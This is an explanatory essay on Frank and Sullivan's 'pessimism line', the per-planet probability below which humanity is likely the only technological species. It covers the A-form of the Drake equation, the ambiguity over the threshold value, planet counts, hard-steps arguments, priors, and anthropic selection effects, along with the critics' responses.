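# Frank and Sullivan's pessimism line: how unlikely technology must be for humanity to be the only case

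## What did Frank and Sullivan ask, and how did they get their number?

The pessimism line is a threshold for the chance that a planet in a suitable orbit will ever produce a species that builds technology. If that chance is below the line, humanity is probably the only such species in the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us. If it is well above the line, there are probably others. The astronomers Adam Frank, of the University of Rochester, and Woodruff Sullivan, of the University of Washington, calculated the line to be about 2.5 × 10^-22 in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, published in the journal *Astrobiology* in 2016. Frank gave the press a rounder figure of one in ten billion trillion.

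The calculation takes two lines, but the result is harder to interpret, partly because Frank and Sullivan also published a second value, a hundred times lower, and put that one in their abstract.

### The Drake equation

They started from a formula of 1961. Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, was preparing a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for signals from other civilizations, and he wrote down everything one would need to know to estimate how many there are to hear. Multiplied together, the items give N, the number of civilizations in our Galaxy that are sending out detectable signals now:

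N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, define the factors in the usual way:

- R is the rate at which stars form in the Galaxy.
- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- n_e is the average number of planets per star that have an environment suited to life and orbit in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet could keep liquid water on its surface.
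- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life emerges.
- f_i is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence appears.
- f_c is the fraction of civilizations whose technology sends detectable signals into space.
- L is the length of time for which they go on sending them.

Drake's group had a fair idea of the first factor and guessed the rest. They assumed that a star with planets would have one to five planets fit for life, and that life and then intelligence would arise on all of them.

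By 2016 astronomers had measured f_p, the fraction of stars with planets, and, roughly, the number of planets in habitable zones. Microlensing surveys, which detect a planet when its gravity briefly brightens the light of a more distant star, had shown that stars usually have planets. NASA's Kepler telescope had watched more than 150,000 stars for four years, looking for the small dip in light when a planet crosses in front of its star. In their preprint, Frank and Sullivan (2015) point out that until recently astronomers knew only the number of stars, and habitable-zone planets might have turned out to be extremely rare.

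The last four factors remained as uncertain as they had been in 1961. No theory predicts f_l, f_i or f_c, and we have only Earth to check a guess against. Even Earth can't be used to check a guess about L, because the only technological civilization we know of has not ended yet.

### From "now" to "ever"

Frank and Sullivan changed the question so that answering it doesn't require L. Drake's N is the number of technological species that exist at one time, so it depends on how long they last. In the same way, the number of people alive today is roughly births per year times years lived, whereas the number ever born depends only on births. Frank and Sullivan therefore asked how many technological species have ever arisen, however briefly they lasted, and called this the "cosmic archaeological question".

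The number of species that ever arose can be far larger than the number alive at any moment. Centauri Dreams' *Perspectives on Cosmic Archaeology* (2016) quotes an example of Sullivan's, in which a thousand civilizations have arisen in our Galaxy and each lasted ten thousand years. Their lifetimes add up to a thousandth of the some ten billion years available, so the average number alive at any moment is about 0.001. The new question is easier to handle because it leaves out how long civilizations last, but a radio astronomer couldn't infer from a "yes" that there is anyone to listen to now.

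With L gone, the rate of star formation can go too, and the total number of stars takes its place. Frank and Sullivan also replaced Drake's f_c with f_t, the chance that an intelligent species develops energy-intensive technology like ours, whether or not its signals leak into space. And they widened the region from the Galaxy to the whole observable universe. The result is what they call the A-form of the equation, A standing for archaeology:

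A = (number of stars × f_p × n_p) × (f_l × f_i × f_t) = N_ast × f_bt

Here n_p is the average number of habitable-zone planets around a star that has planets, so N_ast is the number of habitable-zone planets in the region. The "bio-technical" probability, f_bt, is the chance that any one of those planets ever produces a technological species. Astronomers can estimate N_ast from telescope observations, but nobody knows f_bt.

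### The derivation

For the number of stars in the observable universe Frank and Sullivan take 2 × 10^22. They set f_p at 1.0, so that every star has planets, and n_p at 0.2, so that one star in five has a planet in its habitable zone. Then

N_ast = 2 × 10^22 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 4 × 10^21.

The usual next step would be to guess f_bt and read off A. They ran the equation the other way: choose the value of A that corresponds to humanity being alone, and solve for f_bt. With A = 1,

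f_bt = 1 / (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^-22.

So the pessimism line is one divided by the number of planets. The calculation uses no biology, and it doesn't determine whether the true f_bt is above or below the line.

The same division works for any region. For the Milky Way, they use 6 × 10^10 habitable-zone planets, which puts the line at 1.7 × 10^-11, or one in 60 billion. The chance per planet must be that small before we should expect to be alone in the galaxy. The odds that we are in fact alone depend on f_bt and could be anything. Air & Space Magazine confused the two in its headline "The Odds That We're the Only Advanced Species in the Galaxy Are One in 60 Billion".

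Centauri Dreams tried two values of f_bt. If f_bt is 3 × 10^-9, about 180 technological species have arisen in the Milky Way. If it is 10^-18, ours is almost certainly the only one to have arisen in the Galaxy, but about 4,000 have arisen across the observable universe.

### Why there are two versions of the number

In the abstract of *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, Frank and Sullivan wrote that "humanity is not the only time technological intelligence has evolved" as long as f_bt exceeds about 10^-24. The University of Rochester's news release, which Centauri Dreams reported in early May 2016, gives a threshold of 10^-22 instead. The two thresholds are based on the same number of planets but different values of A.

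In the body of the preprint, Frank and Sullivan set A at 0.01, which they call a conservative value. They explain that if the history of the universe were rerun a hundred times, a lone technological species would turn up only once. Dividing 0.01 by 4 × 10^21 gives their cosmic threshold of 2.5 × 10^-24. But in the table at the end, they use A = 1 to get the Milky Way's threshold of one in 60 billion. With A = 0.01, it would be one in six trillion.

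The mixture soon caused confusion. Sierra and McCally (2016), writing in the university's magazine before the news release came out, give the line as one in a trillion trillion. They quote Frank as reasoning that a chance of one in a trillion per planet would mean a trillion other civilizations. Dividing 10^-12 by 10^-24 does give a trillion, but that method works only if the expected number of species at 10^-24 is one, and it is about a hundredth or less. Multiplying 10^-12 by the actual number of planets gives four billion. The later news release replaced the trillion with ten billion, which is roughly the right size. Ten years on, Baak and Snoek still quote the pessimism line as 2.5 × 10^-24.

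### What a given A means in odds

To decide which version deserves the name, we have to turn A into a probability. A is an expected number, an average over many imagined reruns, so even when A is one, a single run could produce none, one, two or five.

Take Earth as given, and let every other habitable-zone planet have the same small chance f_bt, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − f_bt) multiplied by itself N_ast times. For a number of planets this large that product is practically equal to e^(−A), the value that the Poisson distribution, the standard tool for counting rare events, assigns to a count of zero. The chance that at least one other species arises is what remains:

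P(at least one other) = 1 − e^(−A)

| A | f_bt, if N_ast = 4 × 10^21 | Chance of at least one other species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 × 10^-24 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 × 10^-23 | 10% |
| 0.69 | 1.7 × 10^-22 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^-22 | 63% |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10^-22 | 95% |
| 4.6 | 1.2 × 10^-21 | 99% |

Baak and Snoek show that the formula still holds for several classes of planet, each with its own chance of success, if A is the sum over the classes. Whether the planets are independent matters more than whether they are alike. If life travels between neighbouring planets, for example, successes cluster, and the same A gives a larger chance of no successes.

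The first row contradicts the sentence in the abstract. When f_bt is just above 10^-24, the chance that humanity has company is about 1%, yet the abstract says we are not alone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström noticed this within weeks, in *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials* (2016). In a footnote he calls the extra factor of 0.01 arbitrary and confused, and says it was probably meant to make the estimate conservative but does the opposite. He is right, and the slip is easy to understand, because A = 0.01 is a cautious choice for claiming that we are alone below the line. A cautious claim that we have company above the line needs a larger A, of 3 or 5, which puts the line near 10^-21. Häggström took the 10^-22 in Frank's newspaper article to be a correction, but the figure had been in the preprint's table since October 2015.

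The line is really a band, because f_bt rises by a factor of about 460 between a 1% and a 99% chance of company. Frank and Sullivan come close to saying this in the caption of their graph, where they write that we are likely to be alone only if f_bt falls as low as 2.5 × 10^-24 to 2.5 × 10^-22. The upper end of that range is a little too high, since A = 1 there and the chance of being alone is 37%. But A = 1 is a sensible place to draw a single line, because it is within a factor of 1.5 of even odds, a negligible difference on a scale that covers so many powers of ten.

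At A = 1, Baak and Snoek get a 42% chance that a second technological species exists, instead of 63%. They assume only that at least one such species exists somewhere. The 63% figure assumes that this particular planet has one, which leaves the chance for every other planet unchanged. When A is small, the two answers are about A/2 and A. Which starting point is right depends on what sort of evidence our own existence is, which is disputed, but the choice never changes the chance by more than a factor of two.

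### How much the count of planets matters

The figure of 0.2 planets per star came from a 2013 analysis of Kepler data by Erik Petigura and colleagues. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are We There Yet?* that Petigura's habitable zone runs from half to twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. This makes the figure generous, because the zone includes both Venus and Mars. Frank and Sullivan mention in a footnote that a narrower definition gives 0.06. They also applied the 0.2 figure to all stars, although it was for Sun-like stars.

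More than a decade later, astronomers still disagree on the number. The Kepler team's final result, as given in the review by Fernandes and colleagues, is 0.37 to 0.60 planets per Sun-like star for a cautious habitable zone and 0.58 to 0.88 for an optimistic one. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), which corrects the Kepler counts for companion stars that the telescope could not separate, gives roughly 0.11 to 0.16 and 0.17 to 0.25, respectively. According to Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025), estimates by different groups still vary by more than a factor of ten because planets like Earth lie at the edge of what Kepler could detect. Most Sun-like stars turned out to flicker more than the Sun, and the telescope lost its second reaction wheel in 2013, before it could observe long enough to make up for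 the noise. Astronomers therefore have to extrapolate from larger planets on shorter orbits.

A tenfold disagreement would be serious for most purposes, but here it only moves the pessimism line from 2.5 × 10^-22 to 2.5 × 10^-21 at worst.

The count drops more if it includes only the habitable-zone planets that are actually habitable, though nobody yet knows which those are, according to *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* (2026). Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that make up about 80% of all stars, but their flares may strip a close-in planet of its air, and three of the rocky planets around the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 seem to have no substantial atmosphere, according to *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) leaves out red dwarfs and planets much heavier than Earth. It also allows for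 galaxies with too few heavy elements to build rocky worlds, and subtracts planets exposed to supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and active galactic nuclei. That leaves about 10^18 habitable Earths, some 4,000 times fewer than Frank and Sullivan's count, and raises the pessimism line to 10^-18.

*Eta Earth Revisited II* (2025) uses an even stricter count, including only rocky planets that could hold an atmosphere of nitrogen and oxygen with little carbon dioxide, in a zone fit for complex life. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) adopts a figure of 250,000 such planets for the Milky Way, with an error range from about 10,000 to over seven million. This figure moves the Galaxy's pessimism line from one in 60 billion to one in 250,000. If the count falls by the same proportion in other galaxies, the cosmic line rises to about 6 × 10^-17.

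Geology could take a further share. Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, argue that a communicating civilization needs both land and sea, and plate tectonics that has run for at least half a billion years. They put the fraction of habitable planets that qualify below a ceiling somewhere between 0.00003 and 0.002. Take a round thousandfold cut as a worked example. N_ast falls to 4 × 10^18, and the line rises to 2.5 × 10^-19. Now consider three people with different hunches about f_bt, each of whom had overlooked plate tectonics when counting planets:

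- One believes in 10^-12. Her expected number of species drops from four billion to four million, and she still thinks we have company.
- One believes in 10^-40. He thought we were alone before the cut and thinks so after it.
- One believes in 10^-20. Their expected number goes from 40 to 0.04, and they have to change their mind.

A shift in the line affects only people whose hunch falls within the few powers of ten it crossed. Häggström thinks f_bt could be anywhere from 0.9 down to 10^-100, a range of about a hundred powers of ten, and a thousandfold error in the astronomy moves the line by three of them.

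A requirement such as plate tectonics can lower either N_ast or f_bt, but not both. If someone's f_bt for an ordinary habitable-zone planet already allows for the rarity of plate tectonics, they should raise it a thousandfold when the count shrinks a thousandfold to planets with plate tectonics, which leaves A unchanged. A stricter count therefore raises the pessimism line but does not by itself make other civilizations less likely.

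### "Ever" and "before us"

Frank wrote in the *New York Times*, in a passage Häggström quotes, that above the line "we are not the first". This is a stronger claim than that we are not the only one, because if f_bt is the chance that a planet produces a technological species at any point in its life, then some of the A species have yet to appear, on planets that are still young or still have only microbes.

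Suppose our place in the order of arrival is random. At A = 1, there is a 63% chance that another technological species ever exists, but only a 37% chance that one came before us. At A = 3, the chances are 95% and 68%. We can avoid this gap by letting f_bt cover only what has happened so far, and Frank and Sullivan do at one point define it as the chance that a planet "has ever evolved" such a species. Humanity is so recent that almost any species that has already arisen came before us. But f_bt is then smaller, because it is an average that includes a great many planets too young to have produced such a species.

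Lapi and colleagues estimate that there are 10^18 habitable Earths, of which only a few times 10^17 are older than ours. If evolution elsewhere takes about as long as it did here, only those older planets have had time to produce a technological species before us. The pessimism line for "before us" is therefore a few times 10^-18, several times higher than the line for "ever".

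## Does so small a number make other civilizations likely?

Frank thought so when he took the result to the public. In a *New York Times* essay of 10 June 2016, headlined "Yes, There Have Been Aliens", he wrote that other civilizations "almost certainly existed at some point in cosmic history" and that the pessimism required to doubt it "borders on the irrational". For scale, he took a chance of one in ten billion per planet, which earlier users of the Drake equation had considered highly pessimistic. In a passage that Bownds (2016), in *Yes, there have been aliens*, reprints, he points out that a trillion civilizations would have arisen even so. (Frank rounds the number of planets up to 10^22 in his popular writing. With the 4 × 10^21 of the original paper, the answer is 400 billion.)

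According to Centauri Dreams' *Toward An Archaeology of Exo-Civilizations* (2018), the newspaper's editors chose the headline, which sounded more certain than Frank intended. But the essay sounds almost as certain as the headline.

The multiplication is correct, but it shows only that other civilizations have existed if f_bt is well above 2.5 × 10^-22. To conclude that they have existed, Frank needed a reason to think that f_bt is above this line, and the only one he gave was that the line is very low.

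### Three objections

Three critics replied within two weeks. Häggström wrote that neither the essay nor the paper offers any evidence for a premise the argument needs, that f_bt exceeds the threshold. He listed stages at which evolution might nearly always fail: the origin of life, the first simple cells, cells with a nucleus, sex, many-celled bodies, and tool-using animals with big brains. Anyone who claims that f_bt cannot be tiny has to show that none of these stages is difficult enough to make it tiny.

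In *Fancy Math Can't Make Aliens Real*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Andersen wrote that Frank had combined several biological steps, which may each have been very unlikely, into "a single, tidy unknown". Nobody has reproduced abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, in a laboratory. Simple cells existed for two billion years before they gave rise to eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus from which all animals descend, and as far as we know that happened only once. Eyes evolved many times, but intelligence capable of building spaceships also appeared only once.

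In a reply in *Forbes*, the astrophysicist and science writer Ethan Siegel accepted that more than 10^22 planets have Earth-like conditions, but not that they make intelligent life elsewhere "pretty much a certainty". In *Humanity may be alone in the Universe (Synopsis)*, Siegel (2016) wrote that drawing conclusions about what is out there is "not even science" when so little is known about how life begins and develops.

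### What Frank took back and what he kept

Frank answered in July on NPR's science blog, in a piece still available from Jefferson Public Radio as *Were There Aliens Before Us?* He agreed that he should not have used the word "irrational". He wrote that the data support only a claim about where the line lies, and that one can rationally argue that the true f_bt is below it. He also called the result "embarrassingly trivial", since it is just one divided by the number of planets.

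Frank did not accept that multiplying the chances of life, intelligence and technology into one number, f_bt, leaves out doubt about any of them. He argued that a lower chance at any step already lowers f_bt. If each step has a chance of one in a million, f_bt is 10^-18, and his rounded count of 10^22 planets still implies that 10,000 civilizations have arisen.

That answers Andersen on the arithmetic, but his list of steps still matters because multiplying unknowns widens the uncertainty. If we know only that each of three factors lies between 1 and 10^-10, their product could be anywhere from 1 to 10^-30. That range extends well below the pessimism line, although no single factor comes near it.

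Frank also argued that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. The line represents ten billion trillion real places, with winds and seas, where nature has "run its experiment", so anyone who thinks that all but one of them failed should explain what makes technological intelligence so hard to produce. He added that recent biology favours the optimists. Wentao Ma's computer simulations suggest that the first replicating molecules could have been short, easily formed strands of RNA, and the neurobiologist Lori Marino argues that human intelligence was built on mental abilities that other animals had long possessed. Still, he granted that without more data one must remain "formally agnostic".

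Häggström puts the burden of proof on the other side, and we can't tell from the number of planets who is right. Ten billion trillion planets is a lot if each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a technological civilization, but very few if the chance is 10^-40.

Frank's later statements were less agnostic. In NPR's *In 'Light Of The Stars,' Adam Frank Studies Alien Worlds* (2018), the interviewer took one in ten billion trillion to be the odds that we are alone, and inferred that Frank must be convinced there have been others. "Absolutely," he replied. According to Centauri Dreams, his book of that year compares the figure with the yearly risk of death by lightning, about one in ten million, and says such a death is a thousand trillion times more likely than our being the only civilization ever. Both the interview and the book treat the threshold for f_bt as the probability that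 we are alone.

### Carter's ten steps

Frank's best argument in the July reply was that famous pessimists had not been pessimistic enough. His main example was the physicist Brandon Carter.

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, started from the coincidence that evolution took about four billion years to produce us, which is similar to the roughly ten billion years for which the Sun will shine steadily. Nothing obvious connects the two, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve is unlikely to be close to a star's lifetime and should be either far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared early in the Sun's life. Carter concluded that it is far longer and that we live on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved before the star died. He attributed the slowness to what people now call "hard steps",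 each of which takes longer on average than the star's lifetime.

He then tried some numbers. With at least ten hard steps, and an average completion time of at least 100 solar lifetimes, his formula gives

p < (1/100)^10 = 10^-20

per suitable planet, which he thought "more than sufficient" to make us unique in the visible universe. As Frank pointed out, it isn't. Multiplied by 4 × 10^21 planets, 10^-20 leaves 40 civilizations, or 100 by Frank's rounder count.

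Carter's 10^-20 is an upper limit, but Frank treats it as an estimate. If we put 145 solar lifetimes into the formula instead of 100, the result falls to the pessimism line. Both lifetime figures are guesses, and nothing in biology favours one over the other.

Carter did not settle on ten steps either. On the next page he argues that if there are n hard steps, a planet that completes them all will typically do so with about 1/n of its time left. The Sun has about half its life left, which suggests one or two steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) later revised Carter's count. Frank used five steps, kept the chance of 1/100 for each, and got a combined chance of 10^-10 and a trillion civilizations. This doesn't follow, because the timing is evidence about how many hard steps there were, not how hard they were. Five steps that each took 21,000 solar lifetimes on average would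 bring f_bt down to the line. So would a single step, if it were hard enough. Carter thought a very large value "by no means implausible" given how little we know about the rates.

### Mayr's fifty billion species

In his book, Frank also uses an estimate by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who debated the search for extraterrestrial intelligence with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr thought that perhaps 50 billion species had lived on Earth and that only one had founded a civilization. According to Centauri Dreams, Frank concludes that even by Mayr's standards, at least ten million high-tech civilizations have arisen.

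*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) doesn't support that figure. One in 50 billion is a rate per species on one planet, whereas f_bt is a chance per planet. If we wrongly used it as f_bt, we would get 80 billion civilizations. If we used it as a rate per species and assumed every planet had as many species as Earth, we would expect one civilization on each. Mayr gave the rate only to illustrate how seldom evolution produces high intelligence, and he never estimated the chance per planet.

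Mayr was also answering a different question, whether a radio search could succeed, and he dismissed other galaxies because no search could reach them. Someone can believe that the Milky Way has no other civilizations but that the observable universe does, since the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten billion. Frank's claim that "most pessimists" are really optimists is therefore true only for the observable universe, which many of them had never addressed. It does count against anyone who thinks that one in a billion is low enough to make us unique in the universe.

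### How the answer depends on the starting range

To get from the pessimism line to a probability, we need a prior, which describes how likely we think the possible values of f_bt are before seeing further evidence. When we don't know even the order of magnitude, a common choice is to give every power of ten equal weight, so that f_bt is as likely to lie between 10^-5 and 10^-6 as between 10^-25 and 10^-26. The pessimism line is 21.6 powers of ten below 1, so under this prior the chance that f_bt is above the line is 21.6 divided by the number of powers of ten in the whole range.

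| Lowest value allowed for f_bt | Chance that f_bt is above the line | The same, if habitable-zone planets were a million times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-30 | 72% | 52% |
| 10^-50 | 43% | 31% |
| 10^-100 | 22% | 16% |

The discovery that planets are common makes other civilizations more likely, by 6 to 20 percentage points in these examples. But the choice of lowest value affects the result more, and astronomers have not measured that value.

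The physicist Max Tegmark used this kind of prior to argue in 2014 that we are probably alone, since the range might easily extend to 10^-100 or further. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, points out that if there is no natural place to stop, the range could extend down to the limit set by the number of possible states of the observable universe, 10 raised to the power of minus 10^122. The prior chance that other civilizations exist would then be about 10^-122, and no evidence could persuade someone who held this prior that they do, because even an apparent alien signal would be more likely to be a hoax or a hallucination.

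Lacki's remedy is to spread belief over the number of conditions a planet must meet. Suppose each condition is independent and is met half the time. Ten conditions give a chance of about one in a thousand, and 72 are enough to reach the pessimism line. If we don't know whether the number of conditions is nearer ten, a thousand or a million, we can give each power of ten equal weight. With the number of possible genomes setting the lower limit, this gives an 18% chance that anyone else exists in the observable universe. Other assumptions give between 1.4% and 47%. The result leans towards our being alone, but Lacki warns against confidence in it, and it still depends on which quantity we choose to spread belief evenly over.

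A paper quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) argues that life should emerge either nearly always or hardly ever on planets much like Earth, because conditions would have to be finely balanced for it to emerge about half the time. That seems reasonable, but "hardly ever" could mean a chance above or below the pessimism line. A chance of 10^-15 counts as hardly ever, yet it would still produce four million civilizations.

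### How rare could the origin of life be?

Since f_bt is a product of probabilities, it cannot be larger than its smallest factor, and the factor most likely to be very small is the probability of abiogenesis.

*Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2019) calculates how likely random reactions are to build a self-copying chain of RNA, a molecule that can both carry genetic information and speed up chemical reactions. The reactions add one unit, called a nucleotide, at a time, and a chain probably needs at least 40 to 100 nucleotides before it can copy itself. Life would be nearly certain on an Earth-like planet only if about 20 were enough, and a chain that short is not expected to copy itself. At realistic lengths, the expected number of origins of life in the whole observable universe can be negligible.

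The chance falls steeply with length because there are four kinds of nucleotide. If only one sequence works, each added nucleotide divides the chance of getting it right by four, so 36 more divide it by about 5 × 10^21, roughly the number of habitable-zone planets. A minimum length of 56 instead of 20 could therefore lower the chance from near certainty to the pessimism line, even before accounting for the difficulty of making longer chains.

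Eugene Koonin had taken a similar view in 2007, in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*. He doubted that RNA chemistry alone could explain an efficient copying molecule or translation, the process by which cells make proteins from genetic instructions. He proposed that chance assembled the first system that could both copy and translate. Koonin and Totani both explain our existence by appealing to cosmic inflation, a theory of the early universe on which the whole universe may be so much larger than the part we can see that even an extremely rare event would happen somewhere. Totani estimates that the whole contains more than 10^100 Sun-like stars, compared with 10^22 in the observable part.

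These models show that values far below the line are possible, but they assume that sequences formed at random. If many sequences work, or some process favours useful chains, the odds are far better. Protein folding shows how misleading an assumption of random search can be. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, recall that a moderate-sized protein trying out shapes at random would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to fold. Real proteins fold quickly because their structure guides them towards the right shape. But evolution produced that structure, and before life began some other mechanism would have had to guide chemistry towards useful chains. Ma's short replicators would be one way to avoid needing such a mechanism, if real chemistry behaves like his simulations.

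### Uncertainty instead of best guesses

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to account for this ignorance in the Drake equation. Most users had put a single best guess into each factor. The three illustrate the problem with single guesses using a toy example in which nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^-44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range many times, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together.

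For the real equation, they replaced each guess with a distribution. The most important is the one for abiogenesis. They estimated the uncertainty in the time available (about three powers of ten), the volume of suitable chemical broth (at least 20), and the reaction rate, and took the total to be at least 200. They represented this with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They chose that high central rate because it made their own case harder to make.

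The average number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, because a minority of very crowded outcomes raised the average. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Drawing at random from published estimates of each factor instead gave 30% and 10% for those chances.

Their 38% concerns civilizations that exist now, so it depends on L. If we drop L and keep their other distributions, the chance that f_bt falls below the pessimism line is about 35%. That chance is sensitive to the width of the bell curve. It would be 3% with a standard deviation of ten powers of ten, and 42% with a hundred powers of ten. It could not exceed 50% while the middle stays at one origin per planet, but moving the middle to 10^-50 would raise it to 73%. The 35% therefore summarizes three people's judgement about chemistry, and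 is mainly useful for showing how confident one must be about abiogenesis before the number of planets becomes reassuring.

Sandberg and colleagues also updated their figures to account for our having seen no other civilizations. This raised the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. Hearing no signal from a thousand nearby stars hardly changes that chance. The 85% figure comes from the absence of settlers in our part of the Galaxy, and it depends on how readily civilizations would spread.

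### Were there any hard steps?

The most direct recent challenge to Carter comes from a group that includes Frank. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for some of the forms of life that had to come before us, and evolution moved on as successive "windows of habitability" opened. For example, the atmosphere had no oxygen until long after life began, when microbes supplied it. The long wait would then reflect the pace of planetary change rather than a run of improbable events.

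They also argue that an event that happened only once need not have been improbable, which bears on Andersen's point about eukaryotes. For instance, the first lineage to make a transition may crowd out later ones, in which case we could infer little about the odds from a single surviving origin.

A defender of Carter can reply that even if geology and chemistry set the schedule, it is still a coincidence that it took about half the Sun's lifetime, rather than a hundredth of it or a hundred times as long. One possible answer, which Lacki attributes to the astrophysicist Mario Livio, is that the two timescales are connected. The critical step might be the formation of an ozone layer, which depends on the star's light breaking up water vapour. Stars that do this efficiently live no longer than the Sun. If the timescales are not connected, the windows may usually open too late, in which case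 Earth was lucky in its geology instead of its biology. Bad luck in geology lowers f_bt just as much as bad luck in biology, because f_bt is a chance per habitable-zone planet.

If Mills and colleagues are right, one of the main arguments for a very low f_bt fails. But the geological record is much better evidence of when Earth became fit for animals than of how likely chemistry was to produce a first cell. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except abiogenesis to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell only from 38% to 32%.

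## Does our own existence show that we are above the line?

Häggström thinks our existence probably doesn't show that f_bt is near the pessimism line or above it, because everyone finds that they exist, whether f_bt is low or high. If f_bt were 10^-30, we should expect 4 × 10^-9 technological species in the observable universe, so the chance of even one arising would be about four in a billion. Häggström suspects that the idea that f_bt can't be that small because we exist has influenced much of the discussion about extraterrestrial life, even where nobody spells it out.

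### Carter's selection effect

The standard form of this reply is in the same 1983 paper as the hard steps, though it is a separate argument. Carter imagines a farmer whose barn is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a mousetrap, which is too small for rats, and the first animal he catches is a mouse. Unless mice were very rare, he would have caught a mouse first whichever animal was eating the wheat, so the catch is no evidence about which animal is to blame.

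Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. For the theories that life is common and that it is rare,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | common) / P(evidence | rare)

Carter insists that we calculate both probabilities given the conditions under which we made the observation. One condition is that somebody exists to make it, so the first planet we could study was bound to have life on it. Both probabilities are therefore 1, the odds don't change, and life on Earth has "no discriminating power at all". Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would be evidence that life is common, because that planet could have been empty.

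*Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) uses an urn of red and white balls. Suppose someone draws balls from it while you sleep and wakes you only when a white one comes up. You will see a white ball whether the urn is nearly all white or has one white ball in a billion. Learning that the urn is enormous lowers the smallest proportion of white balls that is consistent with your being awake, but it doesn't make white balls any more common.

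### The size of the whole universe

If the urn held few balls and white ones were extremely rare, you would probably have slept on, so waking is evidence against that case. Similarly, Carter's argument leaves open that our existence should count against any value of f_bt so low that there would probably be nobody anywhere.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work out how strongly it counts. They imagine a reasoner called Alice, who uses everything she knows about herself as evidence. If the universe contains M observers, and each has the same tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, the chance that she exists is εM. The chance that an observer picked at random is Alice, given that she exists, is 1/M. The product is ε, however many observers there are, as long as there is at least one. The size of the population therefore drops out, and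 the probability of Alice's evidence is

ε × [1 − (1 − f)^N]

where N is the number of sites where observers could arise and f is the chance at each. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one site succeeds. It is close to 1 when f is well above 1/N, and it shrinks in proportion to f below that. So our existence is evidence against values of f far below 1/N, but it doesn't help us to choose among the values above.

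N is the number of sites in the whole universe, not only in the part we can see. If it were 4 × 10^21, the number in the observable part, that floor would be the pessimism line and the tempting argument would largely succeed. But Totani estimates that inflation must have stretched distances by a factor of about e^60 to make the sky as uniform as it is, and it would be a coincidence if inflation had stopped at that point. If it lasted twice as long, the universe has 10^78 times the volume of the observable part, so N is about 4 × 10^99 and the floor drops to 2.5 × 10^-100.

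In a universe of that size, an f_bt of 10^-50 would produce 4 × 10^49 civilizations, nearly all of them alone in their own observable universes. Each could wrongly infer that f_bt must be above about 10^-22 because its observable universe contains a civilization. Our observable universe is centered on us, so it had to contain at least one.

### Whitmire's challenge

Daniel Whitmire, of the University of Arkansas, thinks that Carter should not have set both probabilities to 1. In *Abiogenesis* (2022), he traces the mistake to what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Anything we already know has a probability of 1, so if we put that number into Bayes' theorem, no known fact could support a theory. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times. To judge whether it is fair, we have to use the probability of three heads before the tosses, which was 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin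 with two heads. If we started with even odds, the chance that the coin is fair falls to 1/9.

Whitmire treats abiogenesis the same way. Before life began, Earth was one lifeless planet among many similar ones, and life was more likely to start here if abiogenesis is easy. In 2022 he concluded that it is almost certainly easy, but he had set the prior probability close to 1, which made the conclusion unavoidable. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) corrects this and compares two possibilities, that abiogenesis usually takes much less time than a planet stays habitable or that it usually takes much more. He leaves out the case where the two times are similar because unrelated timescales seldom match, which is also Carter's reason in the hard-steps argument. (Of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of one year.) The chance of life starting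 on Earth is then close to 1 if abiogenesis is easy and below 1/10 if it is hard. With equal priors, the probability that it is easy is above 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

But Carter set the probabilities to 1 because of a selection effect, not because the evidence was old. A selection effect comes from how we collect evidence, so judging the evidence in advance doesn't remove it. The farmer can predict before he baits his mousetrap that he will catch a mouse first on either theory. The coin toss is different because someone would have seen the coin land tails, whereas nobody would have been on Earth to notice that life had failed to start.

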